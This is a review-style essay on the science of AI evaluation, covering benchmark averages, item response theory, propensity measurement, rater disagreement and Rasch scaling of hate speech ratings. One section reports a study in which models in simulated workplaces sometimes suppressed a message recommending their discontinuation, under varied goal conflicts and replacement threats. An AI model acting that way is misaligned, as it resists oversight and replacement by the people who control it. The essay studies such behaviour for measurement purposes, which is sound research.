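Voudouris and colleagues compare benchmark averages to a bad way of measuring the temperature of tea. Someone with no theory of heat collects eight indicators: some glass tubes of unknown liquids with one mark on each, a piece of chocolate, and two people's hands. Five of the eight respond, because a liquid passes its mark, the chocolate melts or somebody flinches, so the person records the tea's temperature as 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to get a higher score, but so would the same tea if the collection included more chocolate. In their view, a score of 62.5% on a set of competition mathematics problems is the same sort of number. It can predict the score on more problems from the same source, but it doesn't show which problems the model would fail, or why.

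They think red-teaming fails as measurement for a different reason. A prompt that makes a model misbehave proves the behaviour is possible. But attackers choose prompts because they work, so their success rate is weak evidence of how close the model comes to misbehaving in ordinary use.

*Item response theory*, a family of statistical models from educational testing, looks like a better candidate because it separates the difficulty of a question from the ability of whoever answers it. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that system j gets item i right is

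exp(θⱼ − bᵢ) ÷ (1 + exp(θⱼ − bᵢ)),

where θⱼ is the system's ability and bᵢ the item's difficulty. A system whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is a unit higher succeeds 73% of the time.

Voudouris and colleagues object that evaluators usually estimate systems' abilities and items' difficulties from the same table of right and wrong answers. An item that many systems fail gets a high difficulty, whether it requires a long chain of reasoning or has a mistake in its answer key. The estimates also shift when evaluators add stronger systems to the table or remove weaker ones, whereas a glass's fragility doesn't change when a new brand of glass comes out. A psychometrician could answer that, where the Rasch model fits exactly, the gap between two systems' abilities shouldn't depend on which other systems took the test. That is an advantage, but evaluators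 still wouldn't know what makes an item hard.

Voudouris and colleagues object to using these models without a theory. Researchers on working memory, for instance, can predict that people will find a list harder to recall if the distracting items repeat it in a different order. When difficulty is based on a prediction like that, Voudouris and colleagues do not object to the statistics.

### An experiment with incentives

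Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tried something close to this programme in *Propensity Inference*. They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. They independently varied 12 features, including whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with people's wishes and whether anyone threatened to replace the model. They collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models.

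They measured each effect as a change in odds. A rise in misbehaviour from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by about five and the second by less than 1.2. In their regression, each feature adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds, so they can compare effects between situations where misbehaviour is rare and those where it is common.

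Järviniemi and colleagues also found why raw rates of misbehaviour mean so little in this kind of work. Their first scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, so they had to adjust them until some appeared. If a researcher makes such adjustments only in scenarios that threaten the model, and then removes the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the researcher kept the version that happened to produce the most. They reduced this problem by testing their adjustments on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

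Six of the 12 features were "strategic", meaning they affected whether misbehaviour would serve one of the model's goals. These explained about as much of the behaviour as the other six, which included instructions to act independently and irrelevant filler text. More capable models showed some sign of being more sensitive to goal conflicts, though models varied a lot. A single overall rate of misbehaviour could not have shown these effects.

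### What the statistical rivals can do

Statisticians can answer part of the criticism by putting more theory into their models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models' results on 19 sets of reasoning questions. A standard factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind many scores, found one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. Kearns argues that this factor, which might be called general ability, is largely a stand-in for size, since it rose with the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network.

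Kearns proposes an alternative that lets model size influence several hidden capabilities and links those capabilities to scores by an S-shaped curve. The largest factor's share then fell to 41%, with others at 36% and 14%. A version with the curve but without size gave nearly the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Including size improved two indices that weigh a statistical model's fit against its complexity. When Kearns predicted results on held-out question sets, the average error was 1.156, against 1.473 for an existing method, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.637). The approach can show that tests share something, but a researcher still has to look at the questions and decide what to call it.

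Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, come closer to what the dispositional account requires. Hernández-Orallo co-authored both this paper and the one on dispositions. The team wrote 18 rubrics for rating a question's demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, at levels from 0 to 5 and above. GPT-4o, a language model, then used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The ratings are based on a question's content, so they don't depend on which systems got it right.

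To find a system's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, plot the success rate at each level of demand and fit a curve. The ability is the level at which the system succeeds half the time. On natural science, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had an ability of 4.3 and an average accuracy of 62%. If an evaluator filled the test with copies of its hardest questions, the average would fall below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3, an invariance that the tea drinker's method lacked.

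The ratings also predict individual results. Zhou and colleagues used them to forecast which questions each of 15 models would get right. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right had received a higher forecast than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect forecasts give 1. The forecasts scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions did as well on familiar kinds but scored 0.79 on new tasks.

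Zhou and colleagues' claim to have built ratio scales, on which level 4 is twice the demand of level 2, is weaker. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can answer a level 2 question and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. Counted in powers of ten, the level 4 demand is three times the level 2 demand, not twice. They leave proper calibration to future work, and their predictions don't depend on the ratios.

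Their choice of tasks is a more serious limit for qualities like helpfulness. They included only tasks with a single objective answer, which ruled out any reply to the worried 28-year-old. They later removed about 12% of the remaining questions because two judge models didn't clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly, perhaps in some cases because the question was subjective.

### Too little and too much

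More ability never makes a right answer less likely, but more of a propensity can. A reckless investment adviser and one who is too frightened to recommend anything both do badly. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore replace the rising curve with a hill. If θ is now the strength of the propensity, and b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits a task, then

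P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, a sets how steep the sides of the curve are, and A raises its peak to exactly 1. The probability of success is close to one half at either limit. Without an upper limit, the last factor becomes 1 and the formula becomes an ordinary ability curve.

They tested it on propensities such as risk aversion and the habit of answering without knowing the answer, using system prompts that pushed 12 models towards one extreme or the other. The estimates mostly moved in the direction the prompts pushed. On benchmarks that the forecasting method had not seen, adding propensities to capabilities raised AUROC by 0.019 on average, and 10 of the 12 models became more predictable. On benchmarks it had seen, the gain was only 0.0015, which may be due to chance.

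Someone has to supply b₁ and b₂ to use the formula. In one example this is easy because the limits can be calculated from the amounts of money involved. A system that likes red must choose the pot with more money, and the red pot holds $100 while the blue pot holds $101. Even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but a stronger preference would be harmless if the blue pot held $200.

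*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 propensities, including altruism, respect for tradition and Machiavellianism. For most of them, the target ranges come from judgment rather than arithmetic. Experts wrote rubrics for these propensities, one language model wrote questions with a target range for each, and a second model assigned its own range to each question. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and to within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Picking at random among the six ranges in use would give 17% and 44%. The second model therefore recovered much of the first model's targets, but both sets of ranges were based on the same experts' opinion of how much altruism, for example, a situation calls for.

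### Axioms and crash tests

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, wants to start with the axioms that a relation such as "at least as capable as" must satisfy before numbers can represent it. One of them, transitivity, can fail even in a simple case. Suppose three models rank, from best to worst, A, B, C at mathematics, B, C, A at law, and C, A, B at programming. If the more capable of two models is the one that wins on most subjects, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and no three numbers can have that order. An evaluator can still publish an average for each model, but the averages impose an order that the comparisons didn't have.

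Perrier proposes combining such axioms with probability theory, metrology and psychometrics. The proposal is a plan for a theory, and Perrier acknowledges that the axioms that work for length may have no counterpart for fairness or alignment. Proving that a property has no consistent order could still be useful, because evaluators could then stop publishing rankings based on it.

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that a science of evaluation needs theories that yield testable hypotheses, instruments that give consistent results, findings that hold outside the laboratory, and repeated refinement of all three. They find the field weakest at assessing real use. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with it.

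This approach is modeled on the safety testing of cars and medicines. The history of car safety also shows that even very precise measurements of the force on a dummy's head can't determine whose safety a test should cover. "Crashworthiness" once concerned only the people inside a car, and European regulators later widened it to include pedestrians and cyclists.

### Deciding what counts as v

The same choice is built into p(v | π, θ), because an evaluator has to define v before counting it. In the honesty example, the curve measures obedience to a rule under pressure. A model could give forbidden advice with complete candour, or refuse and lie about the reason, so a company that published the curve as an honesty score would be misdescribing it.

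An evaluator could instead count false statements, and varying the incentives would then be very informative. If a model gives the right figure when nothing is at stake and a wrong one when the right figure would disappoint the user, ignorance can't explain the difference. But suppose the model tells a medical student that people with untreated coarctation live to 35 on average, and leaves the figure out when a frightened patient asks about the same condition. An evaluator can measure how often this happens and how frightened a patient must seem before the model omits the figure. Some people would call the omission dishonest and others would call it tactful, and more precise measurements wouldn't settle the disagreement.

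Järviniemi and colleagues made this choice separately for each of 11 scenarios. They wrote a description of "unsanctioned" behaviour for each one, and a judge model checked for that specific act, such as suppressing a particular message. This made the counting reliable, and they report that misclassifications were rare. It also means the combined result covers 11 acts that the researchers thought people would disapprove of. They avoided the word "misaligned" because it would imply that the model's values had caused the behaviour.

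A property can be subjective and still be a disposition. If a reassuring reply is one that tends to make readers feel reassured, v can be the reader's response, and π then includes the reader's state of mind. Being reassuring is then a disposition of the reply, as fragility is a disposition of a glass. Value-laden and contested properties are harder to treat this way, and some can be reduced to countable behaviour much more fully than others.

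| Property | What an evaluator can count | What someone must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Correct answers that the model abandons when the user objects | Whether softer wording counts as giving way |
| Honesty | Falsehoods that appear only under pressure | Whether omissions and kind evasions count |
| Fairness | Differences in error rates between groups | Which of several conflicting definitions to use |
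| Harmfulness | Injuries to people who follow the advice | How to weigh one grave injury against many slight ones |
| Good judgement | Decisions that match those of an expert panel | Who sits on the panel, and whether the panel is right |

Most of what people mean by sycophancy can be counted. Honesty and fairness can be measured as behaviour once someone has chosen a definition, though most of the dispute about fairness is over which definition to choose. Harmfulness can be broken down into a list of outcomes, but these can't be combined into a total. Good judgement can hardly be reduced to behaviour at all, because agreement with a panel is a different property, and a model with better judgement than the panel would score worse. The same is largely true of helpfulness, except for effects that an evaluator can check, such as whether the reader went for the echocardiogram.

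Even with a definition of dishonesty, people have to judge whether each reply fits it. With 10,000 replies, one rater can estimate a rate of 20% to within about one percentage point. If a second rater applies the same definition to the same replies and finds dishonesty in 30% of them, collecting another 10,000 replies won't reduce the difference.

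## When raters disagree, is it error or information?

The two raters who found dishonesty in 20% and 30% of the same replies may have disagreed because one of them was tired, or because one grew up in a family that kept bad news from the sick and sees kindness where the other sees dishonesty. The percentages would look the same in both cases. An evaluator would want to correct a tired rater's mistakes, but it isn't clear that a disagreement about what counts as dishonest needs correcting.

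### Where disagreement comes from

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and signal when the task requires raters to draw on their own beliefs and experience. In practice there are more than two possibilities. For example, raters might have to decide whether a reply is honest if it leaves out a life expectancy figure that frightened the patient.

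| Source of disagreement | How it could divide the raters | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse of attention | One rater skims the reply and misses the omission | Show the same reply again later, and include items with obvious answers |
| Vague instructions | The guidelines don't mention omissions | Add a rule about omissions |
| Ambiguous item | The patient's message doesn't make clear whether they want the figure | Add the missing detail to the message |
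| Different experience | One rater has had a frightening diagnosis | Compare raters with and without that experience, and ask for their reasons |
| Different values | One rater puts candour above comfort | See whether the rater takes the same side on similar replies |
| Opinion made up on the spot | One rater has never considered the question and just picks an answer | Repeat or reword the question |

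These checks can mislead. A rule about omissions will probably end the disagreement even if the raters have different values, because they will follow the rule instead of their own judgement.

Repeated ratings are more informative, because they show how much a rater disagrees with himself or herself. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates what a rater believes the right label is from how reliably the rater expresses that belief. For numerical scores, a simple version is

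yᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ,

where μⱼ is the average view of item j, δᵢⱼ is the difference between that average and rater i's own view, and εᵢⱼ is an error that changes from one occasion to the next. Two raters' scores for the same item differ because of both δ and ε, but one rater's two scores for it differ only because of ε. Suppose that the squared gap averages 900 between different raters and 400 between a rater's first and second scores. Then instability accounts for 400/900, or about 44%, of the disagreement, and lasting differences between raters account for the rest. Raters who remember their first answer will seem more stable than they are. The calculation also can't tell whether a lasting difference comes from values or from a different reading of the instructions.

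### What an agreement score measures

Evaluators often summarise disagreement in one number. A common choice is alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, describes as a measure of how far data from several raters or instruments can be trusted to represent something worth analysing. It is

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement that the evaluator observes and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if somebody dealt out the same ratings at random. As with Cohen's κ, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

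Suppose two raters check ten comments for toxicity. Each marks one comment as toxic, but they choose different ones. They agree on the other eight, so raw agreement is 80% and Dₒ is 0.2. Their 20 ratings consist of 2 "toxic" and 18 "not toxic". If someone draws two of these ratings at random, the probability that they differ is

Dₑ = 2 × (2/20) × (18/19) ≈ 0.189,

so α is about −0.06. The raters did slightly worse than chance, because nearly all the ratings are "not toxic" and they never agreed on a toxic comment.

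Alpha can vary widely at the same level of raw agreement. If the raters had agreed that four comments were toxic and four were harmless, and had disagreed in opposite directions on the last two, agreement would still be 80% but alpha would be 0.62. If each had marked only one comment as toxic, and it was the same comment, alpha would be 1. With ten items and a rare category, changing which comment one rater marks can therefore move alpha from below zero to 1.

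Larger samples don't always help. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives the example of 100 posts, one of which is hateful. If one rater finds it and the other misses it, they agree on 99% of the posts, but Cohen's κ and alpha are both 0. The project trained people who knew Myanmar's politics to label posts, and held feedback sessions for them to discuss each other's labels. Average agreement rose from about 69% to 93% by the fourth round. Much of the early disagreement probably came from unclear instructions or lack of practice, although discussion can also raise agreement by making hesitant raters defer to confident ones.

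A low alpha shows that the evaluator can't treat the raters as interchangeable, so any one score depends partly on who gave it. It doesn't show why they disagree, or that any of them did a bad job.

### One true label or several

For decades, most machine learning researchers assumed that each item had one true label and that a rater who disagreed with it had made a mistake. The simplest way to remove such mistakes is to take a majority vote. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a more refined method, which estimates how often each rater gives each answer when the true label is k. With those rates, the probability that the true label is k is

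P(k | answers) ∝ P(k) × ∏ᵣ P(answer of rater r | k).

Suppose toxic and harmless comments are equally common. Two raters who are right 60% of the time call a comment toxic, and one who is right 95% of the time calls it harmless. The odds that it is toxic are (0.6/0.4)² × (0.05/0.95), or about 0.12 to 1, so the method labels it harmless despite the majority vote. The method can estimate raters' accuracy without an answer key. It can start from the majority labels, estimate each rater's error rates against them, use those rates to revise the labels, and repeat until the results stop changing.

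This is a sensible way to combine opinions on whether an X-ray shows a fracture, but it is riskier for toxicity. Researchers have found that non-Black raters are more likely to label African American English as toxic. If most raters in a pool do this, the method will tend to treat their shared judgement as the truth and assign high error rates to the Black raters who disagree. Researchers can't detect the problem from the labels alone, because the method assumes that there is one true label and that raters' mistakes are independent.

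Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that researchers who look for a single truth discard information. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all hold. For example, there may be several reasonable answers to whether a comment is toxic, even if there may be only one right answer to whether a picture contains a bird. Even in natural language inference, a task that sounds like logic because raters judge whether one sentence follows from another, a study that Plank cites found plausible variation in at least 20% of the data.

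Researchers in the related school of *perspectivism* want to keep each rater's label when they train and test models. Plank similarly urges researchers to publish individual labels along with information about the raters. She also notes that even papers on learning from variation mostly test their methods against a single gold label.

Plank lists separating raters' mistakes from reasonable variation as an open problem. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) declines to classify variation as signal or noise in advance, which seems right, since one dataset can contain both. For example, a rater who missed the word "not" will usually change the label once somebody points it out, but a rater who thinks doctors should sometimes withhold frightening statistics may hear all the opposing reasons and keep the label.

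### Asking for a rule or an opinion

An evaluator can avoid some of this sorting by deciding beforehand what kind of answer to collect. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *descriptive* annotation, which asks for raters' own opinions, from *prescriptive* annotation, which asks them to apply a standard somebody else wrote. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive annotation, while a social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive annotation, even if its moderators dislike the policy.

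To show the difference, they randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, which works with more than two raters.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
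| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters given a short definition agreed with each other no more than raters asked for their personal opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed on. The raters with a short definition therefore seem to have fallen back on their own views. Many evaluations put raters in this position by asking which reply is more "helpful" and explaining the term in a sentence. Röttger and colleagues think this produces the least useful data, which neither represent people's opinions nor reflect one standard consistently.

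The high κ in the second group is evidence only of reliability, since raters can apply rules consistently without believing them. Writing rules takes expertise, and no set of rules covers every case. But outsiders can criticise written guidelines, as they could with the patterns for demeaning text.

The choice also changes what disagreement means. In prescriptive work, a low κ is a reason to look for careless raters or gaps in the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues say that in descriptive work, a low κ can at best show how subjective the task is. Raters giving their own opinions can still make mistakes, but the evaluator has no standard for identifying them.

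### How much groups differ

If disagreement were only random error, it would not depend on raters' backgrounds. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) tested how much it does when people judge the safety of chatbots. In one part of the study, 123 Americans, recruited to balance age and ethnicity, each rated the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The raters answered 16 questions on harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

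In-house safety experts had also labelled the conversations, and their label differed from the majority's in 34% of cases. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. The experts define the company's rating guidelines, so they may have been applying a policy while the public gave an opinion. The majority label also doesn't show how divided the raters were, since a conversation that 45 of the 104 considered unsafe would still count as safe.

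Groups differed in how much their members agreed with one another, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latino raters had the highest reliability coefficient, while white raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analysed these ratings together with those from two other rounds, a total of 1,340 conversations and 252 raters. A statistical model based only on the identities of the rater and the conversation accounted for 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding ethnicity, gender, age, education and the round of data collection raised this to 60.4%, and those variables by themselves accounted for 28.1%. Background therefore overlaps heavily with the differences between individual raters and adds little to a model that already includes rater identity. The 28.1% also overstates the effect of background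 because it includes differences between the rounds, which used different conversations and recruited raters from different countries.

People also differ in which models they prefer. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the replies on a sliding scale from "terrible" to "perfect". PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences could come from people asking about different topics, since ranks also changed with the topic. But people who asked the same question, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers.

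For the American sample, Kirk and colleagues looked for the model that would most often be people's first choice. A participant who saw that model beside three others picked at random had only a 45% chance of preferring it. They also simulated letting 100 people choose a model for everybody. When all 100 were white, the population as a whole did slightly better on average than when the 100 were representative, but non-white people did worse.

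The models in PRISM date from 2023, but *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a larger study, also found differences between groups. In it, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared pairs of models from a set of 28. The three researchers work at Prolific, the platform that supplied the participants. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so some of these shifts may reflect small differences in preference.

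Participants rated the two models as tied on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but chose a tie for overall winner in only 10%. They picked their own topics, and an ordinary chat about recipes rarely gives a model an opportunity to be unsafe, so a tie may mean only that the conversation didn't test these qualities in either model.

A country's average also may not show how much people within it disagree. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among replies that the researchers had selected to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely in every country. Replies that models wrote themselves, in English, fitted only 41% of people's preferences. In 60% to 80% of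 cases, a set of four replies from one model contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first.

Agreement between raters can be misleading when the replies they compare are too similar. If a grieving person writes to a chatbot and all four replies offer secular comfort, a religious rater and an atheist may well pick the same one. The evaluator would record agreement, although the two would have disagreed if one reply had mentioned faith.

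In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of offensive comments from 4,309 people in 21 countries and asked about their moral values, since people from one region don't all think alike. Ratings differed substantially between regions, and individual moral values helped shape those differences. All the comments were in English, so some differences could come from how well people understood them.

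In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained 27%. These results suggest that knowing someone's age, education and politics won't tell an evaluator much about how they will rate a given request. They don't show what share of the disagreement comes from traits, because the figures for traits are low partly due to differences between requests that everyone noticed. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that variation may depend more on how individuals react to certain items than on the raters' characteristics or the items alone. Recruiting one person from each group therefore doesn't capture what the groups think.

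### Opinions that change when the question is repeated

A single round of ratings can't show whether raters are divided or indifferent. Suppose 100 people rate a reply and 50 call it harmful. They could all have firm opinions that happen to split evenly, or they could all have no opinion and answer at random. The evaluator can tell which by asking the same people again a month later, because nobody with a firm opinion will change their answer, whereas about 50 people will if they are all answering at random.

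Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that AI developers have neglected the possibility that ratings may not express genuine preferences. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models to give replies that people rate highly. Work on keeping disagreement in the data has mostly assumed that the ratings express preferences. But in 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same questions at different times, their answers on several political issues were only weakly related. Survey researchers call answers with no opinion behind them *non-attitudes*. In other cases people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording can produce a different answer.

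Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in PRISM and PluriHarms where the same person had rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs of ratings (about 20%) differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical, and classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. They had selected these cases because the scores conflicted, so the results don't mean that 57% of all PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. People in PRISM also rated up to four replies side by side, so a greeting may have scored 100 next to poor replies and much less next to good ones.

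Raters in PluriHarms were mostly fairly consistent when a request was reworded, but a sizeable minority of their ratings changed a great deal. Ratings differed by at least 15 points in 36% of the pairs of requests, though more than half of those pairs had real differences in meaning. It is fairer to count only the pairs that the researchers judged equivalent. In those pairs, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

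Carelessness doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistencies even among people who passed attention checks. Other researchers have found less error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets contain disagreement, and that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of those cases. The difference may arise because someone who reads a reply carefully and invents an opinion about it hasn't made an error in that sense, even though they might give a different answer next week.

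When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the inconsistent raters in PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. They take this as evidence that inconsistency biases results towards leniency. But a rater who scores everything 100 is perfectly consistent, and raters who use the middle of the scale have room to vary in both directions. Filtering for consistency could therefore favour people with extreme views over people who weigh each case.

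Filters for unreliable raters can also remove sincere dissent. In the DICES data, the researchers treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one warning sign of unreliability. They checked flagged raters by hand before excluding anyone, but a person with rare and firmly held views would have been flagged in a dataset meant to preserve such views. A retest is fairer because it compares raters' answers with their own earlier answers.

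Retests can't show whether raters interpret a question the same way, however. Ghafouri and colleagues describe three raters, one of whom takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and the third actionable. Each could give the same scores every time and still be measuring something different from the others. An evaluator who concludes that they have different values would naturally give each of them a different model, when a clearer question might have been enough. To tell which explanation is right, the evaluator has to ask the raters what they thought "helpful" meant.

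## How can a rater's strictness be separated from what is rated?

Raters who agree on what a word means can still differ in how strictly they apply it. Suppose one examiner gives two essays 62 and 55, and another gives the same essays 71 and 64. They agree on which essay is better and by how much, but a student marked by the first examiner gets nine marks fewer for the same work. Educational testers have long estimated how strict each examiner is and corrected scores for it. Some researchers now apply the same method to the people and language models that rate text.

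### An equation with four terms

The simple Rasch model, which compares a system's ability with a question's difficulty, has no term for a marker. In the late 1980s the psychometrician John Linacre added one. Applied to hate speech, his *many-facet Rasch model* is

log(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − λⱼ − τₖ.

Here Pₖ is the probability that rater j, answering question i about comment n, chooses response category k, such as "strongly agree". Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next category down, such as "agree". The left side is therefore the log-odds of the higher category over the lower one, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The terms on the right are:

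- θₙ, the hatefulness of the comment
- δᵢ, the difficulty of the question (a comment must be more hateful before raters agree that it calls for genocide than before they agree that it is insulting)
- λⱼ, the severity of the rater
- τₖ, the threshold of the category, or how hard it is to move up to it from the one below

The term "severity" comes from exams, where a severe examiner gives low marks. On this scale a higher mark means a more hateful comment, so a severe rater is less likely to call a comment hateful.

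Suppose a comment has a hatefulness of 1, and the difficulty and the threshold are both 0. For a rater with severity −1, the log-odds are 1 − (−1) = 2. The odds are about 7.4 to 1, so a rater choosing between the two categories picks the higher one with probability 0.88. For a rater with severity +1, the log-odds are 0 and the probability is 0.50. The two raters will often disagree, although both are responding to the same hatefulness.

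The equation also applies outside hate speech. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), θ is the quality of a summary and δ belongs to the aspect of quality that the raters are scoring.

### Why the data must fit the model

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, describe two commitments that distinguish Rasch measurement from item response theory in general. One is *invariance*, the requirement that the instrument work the same way whichever raters, questions and comments a researcher uses. The equation has this property because its terms only add and subtract. If one rater answers one question about two comments, the difference in log-odds is

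(θ₁ − δᵢ − λⱼ − τₖ) − (θ₂ − δᵢ − λⱼ − τₖ) = θ₁ − θ₂.

The rater and the question cancel out, so any other rater or question should give the same gap between the comments.

Many other models in item response theory give each question its own slope, a number that multiplies the terms and reflects how sharply the question separates mild comments from hateful ones. Suppose question A has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and question B has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 0.5. For a comment with hatefulness 0, the log-odds are 0 on A and −1 on B, so raters agree more readily with A. For a comment with hatefulness 2, they are 2 on A and 3 on B, so raters agree more readily with B. Neither question is harder for every comment, and the gap between the two comments depends on the question, since it is 2 on A and 4 on B.

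The other commitment is that the data must fit the model. When a model fits badly, statisticians often choose a more flexible one. A Rasch researcher keeps the model and takes the bad fit as a sign that something is wrong with a question, a rater or the definition of the construct. The model's assumptions are demanding. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that the standard version treats all raters as equally consistent and all questions as equally discriminating, which may be unrealistic. Generalised versions relax these assumptions and should predict ratings better, but they lose the cancellation described above, which was the reason for saying that a comment's score doesn't depend on who rated it.

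### Building a scale of hate speech

The largest test of the method on contested language is the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, described in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020). The team built it from 50,070 comments on YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They first defined a scale from supportive speech through neutral speech, bias, hostility, dehumanisation and violence to genocide. They estimated that hate speech makes up less than 1% of online comments, so they picked more comments from the ends of the scale.

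The 11,143 raters were Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They answered ten questions about each comment that concerned an identity group. Nine covered sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, status, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, and whether the comment attacked or defended the group. The tenth asked directly whether the comment was hate speech.

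A rater's severity can only be estimated if other raters score some of the same comments. If one person rates 20 comments that nobody else sees and gives them all low scores, the comments may be mild or the rater may be severe. Kennedy and colleagues therefore gave each rater 20 new comments and six from a small reference set. About four people rated each new comment, and hundreds rated the reference set. This linked all the raters in a single network, so the researchers could compare two people who had no comments in common through other raters who shared comments with both.

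*Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (2020), a longer first version of the work, reports that the questions ranked in difficulty as the team expected, from −2.62 for sentiment to 3.11 for genocide. A comment that swore at an immigrant for not learning the language scored 1.18, and one in which a bisexual person offered to listen to a friend scored −2.99. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) reports scores from −8.21 to 6.30, with a standard deviation of 2.31, in the part of the corpus it analyses. The categories at the upper end of the scale were less distinct than in the theory, since average scores hardly differed between hostile and dehumanising comments, or between violent and genocidal ones.

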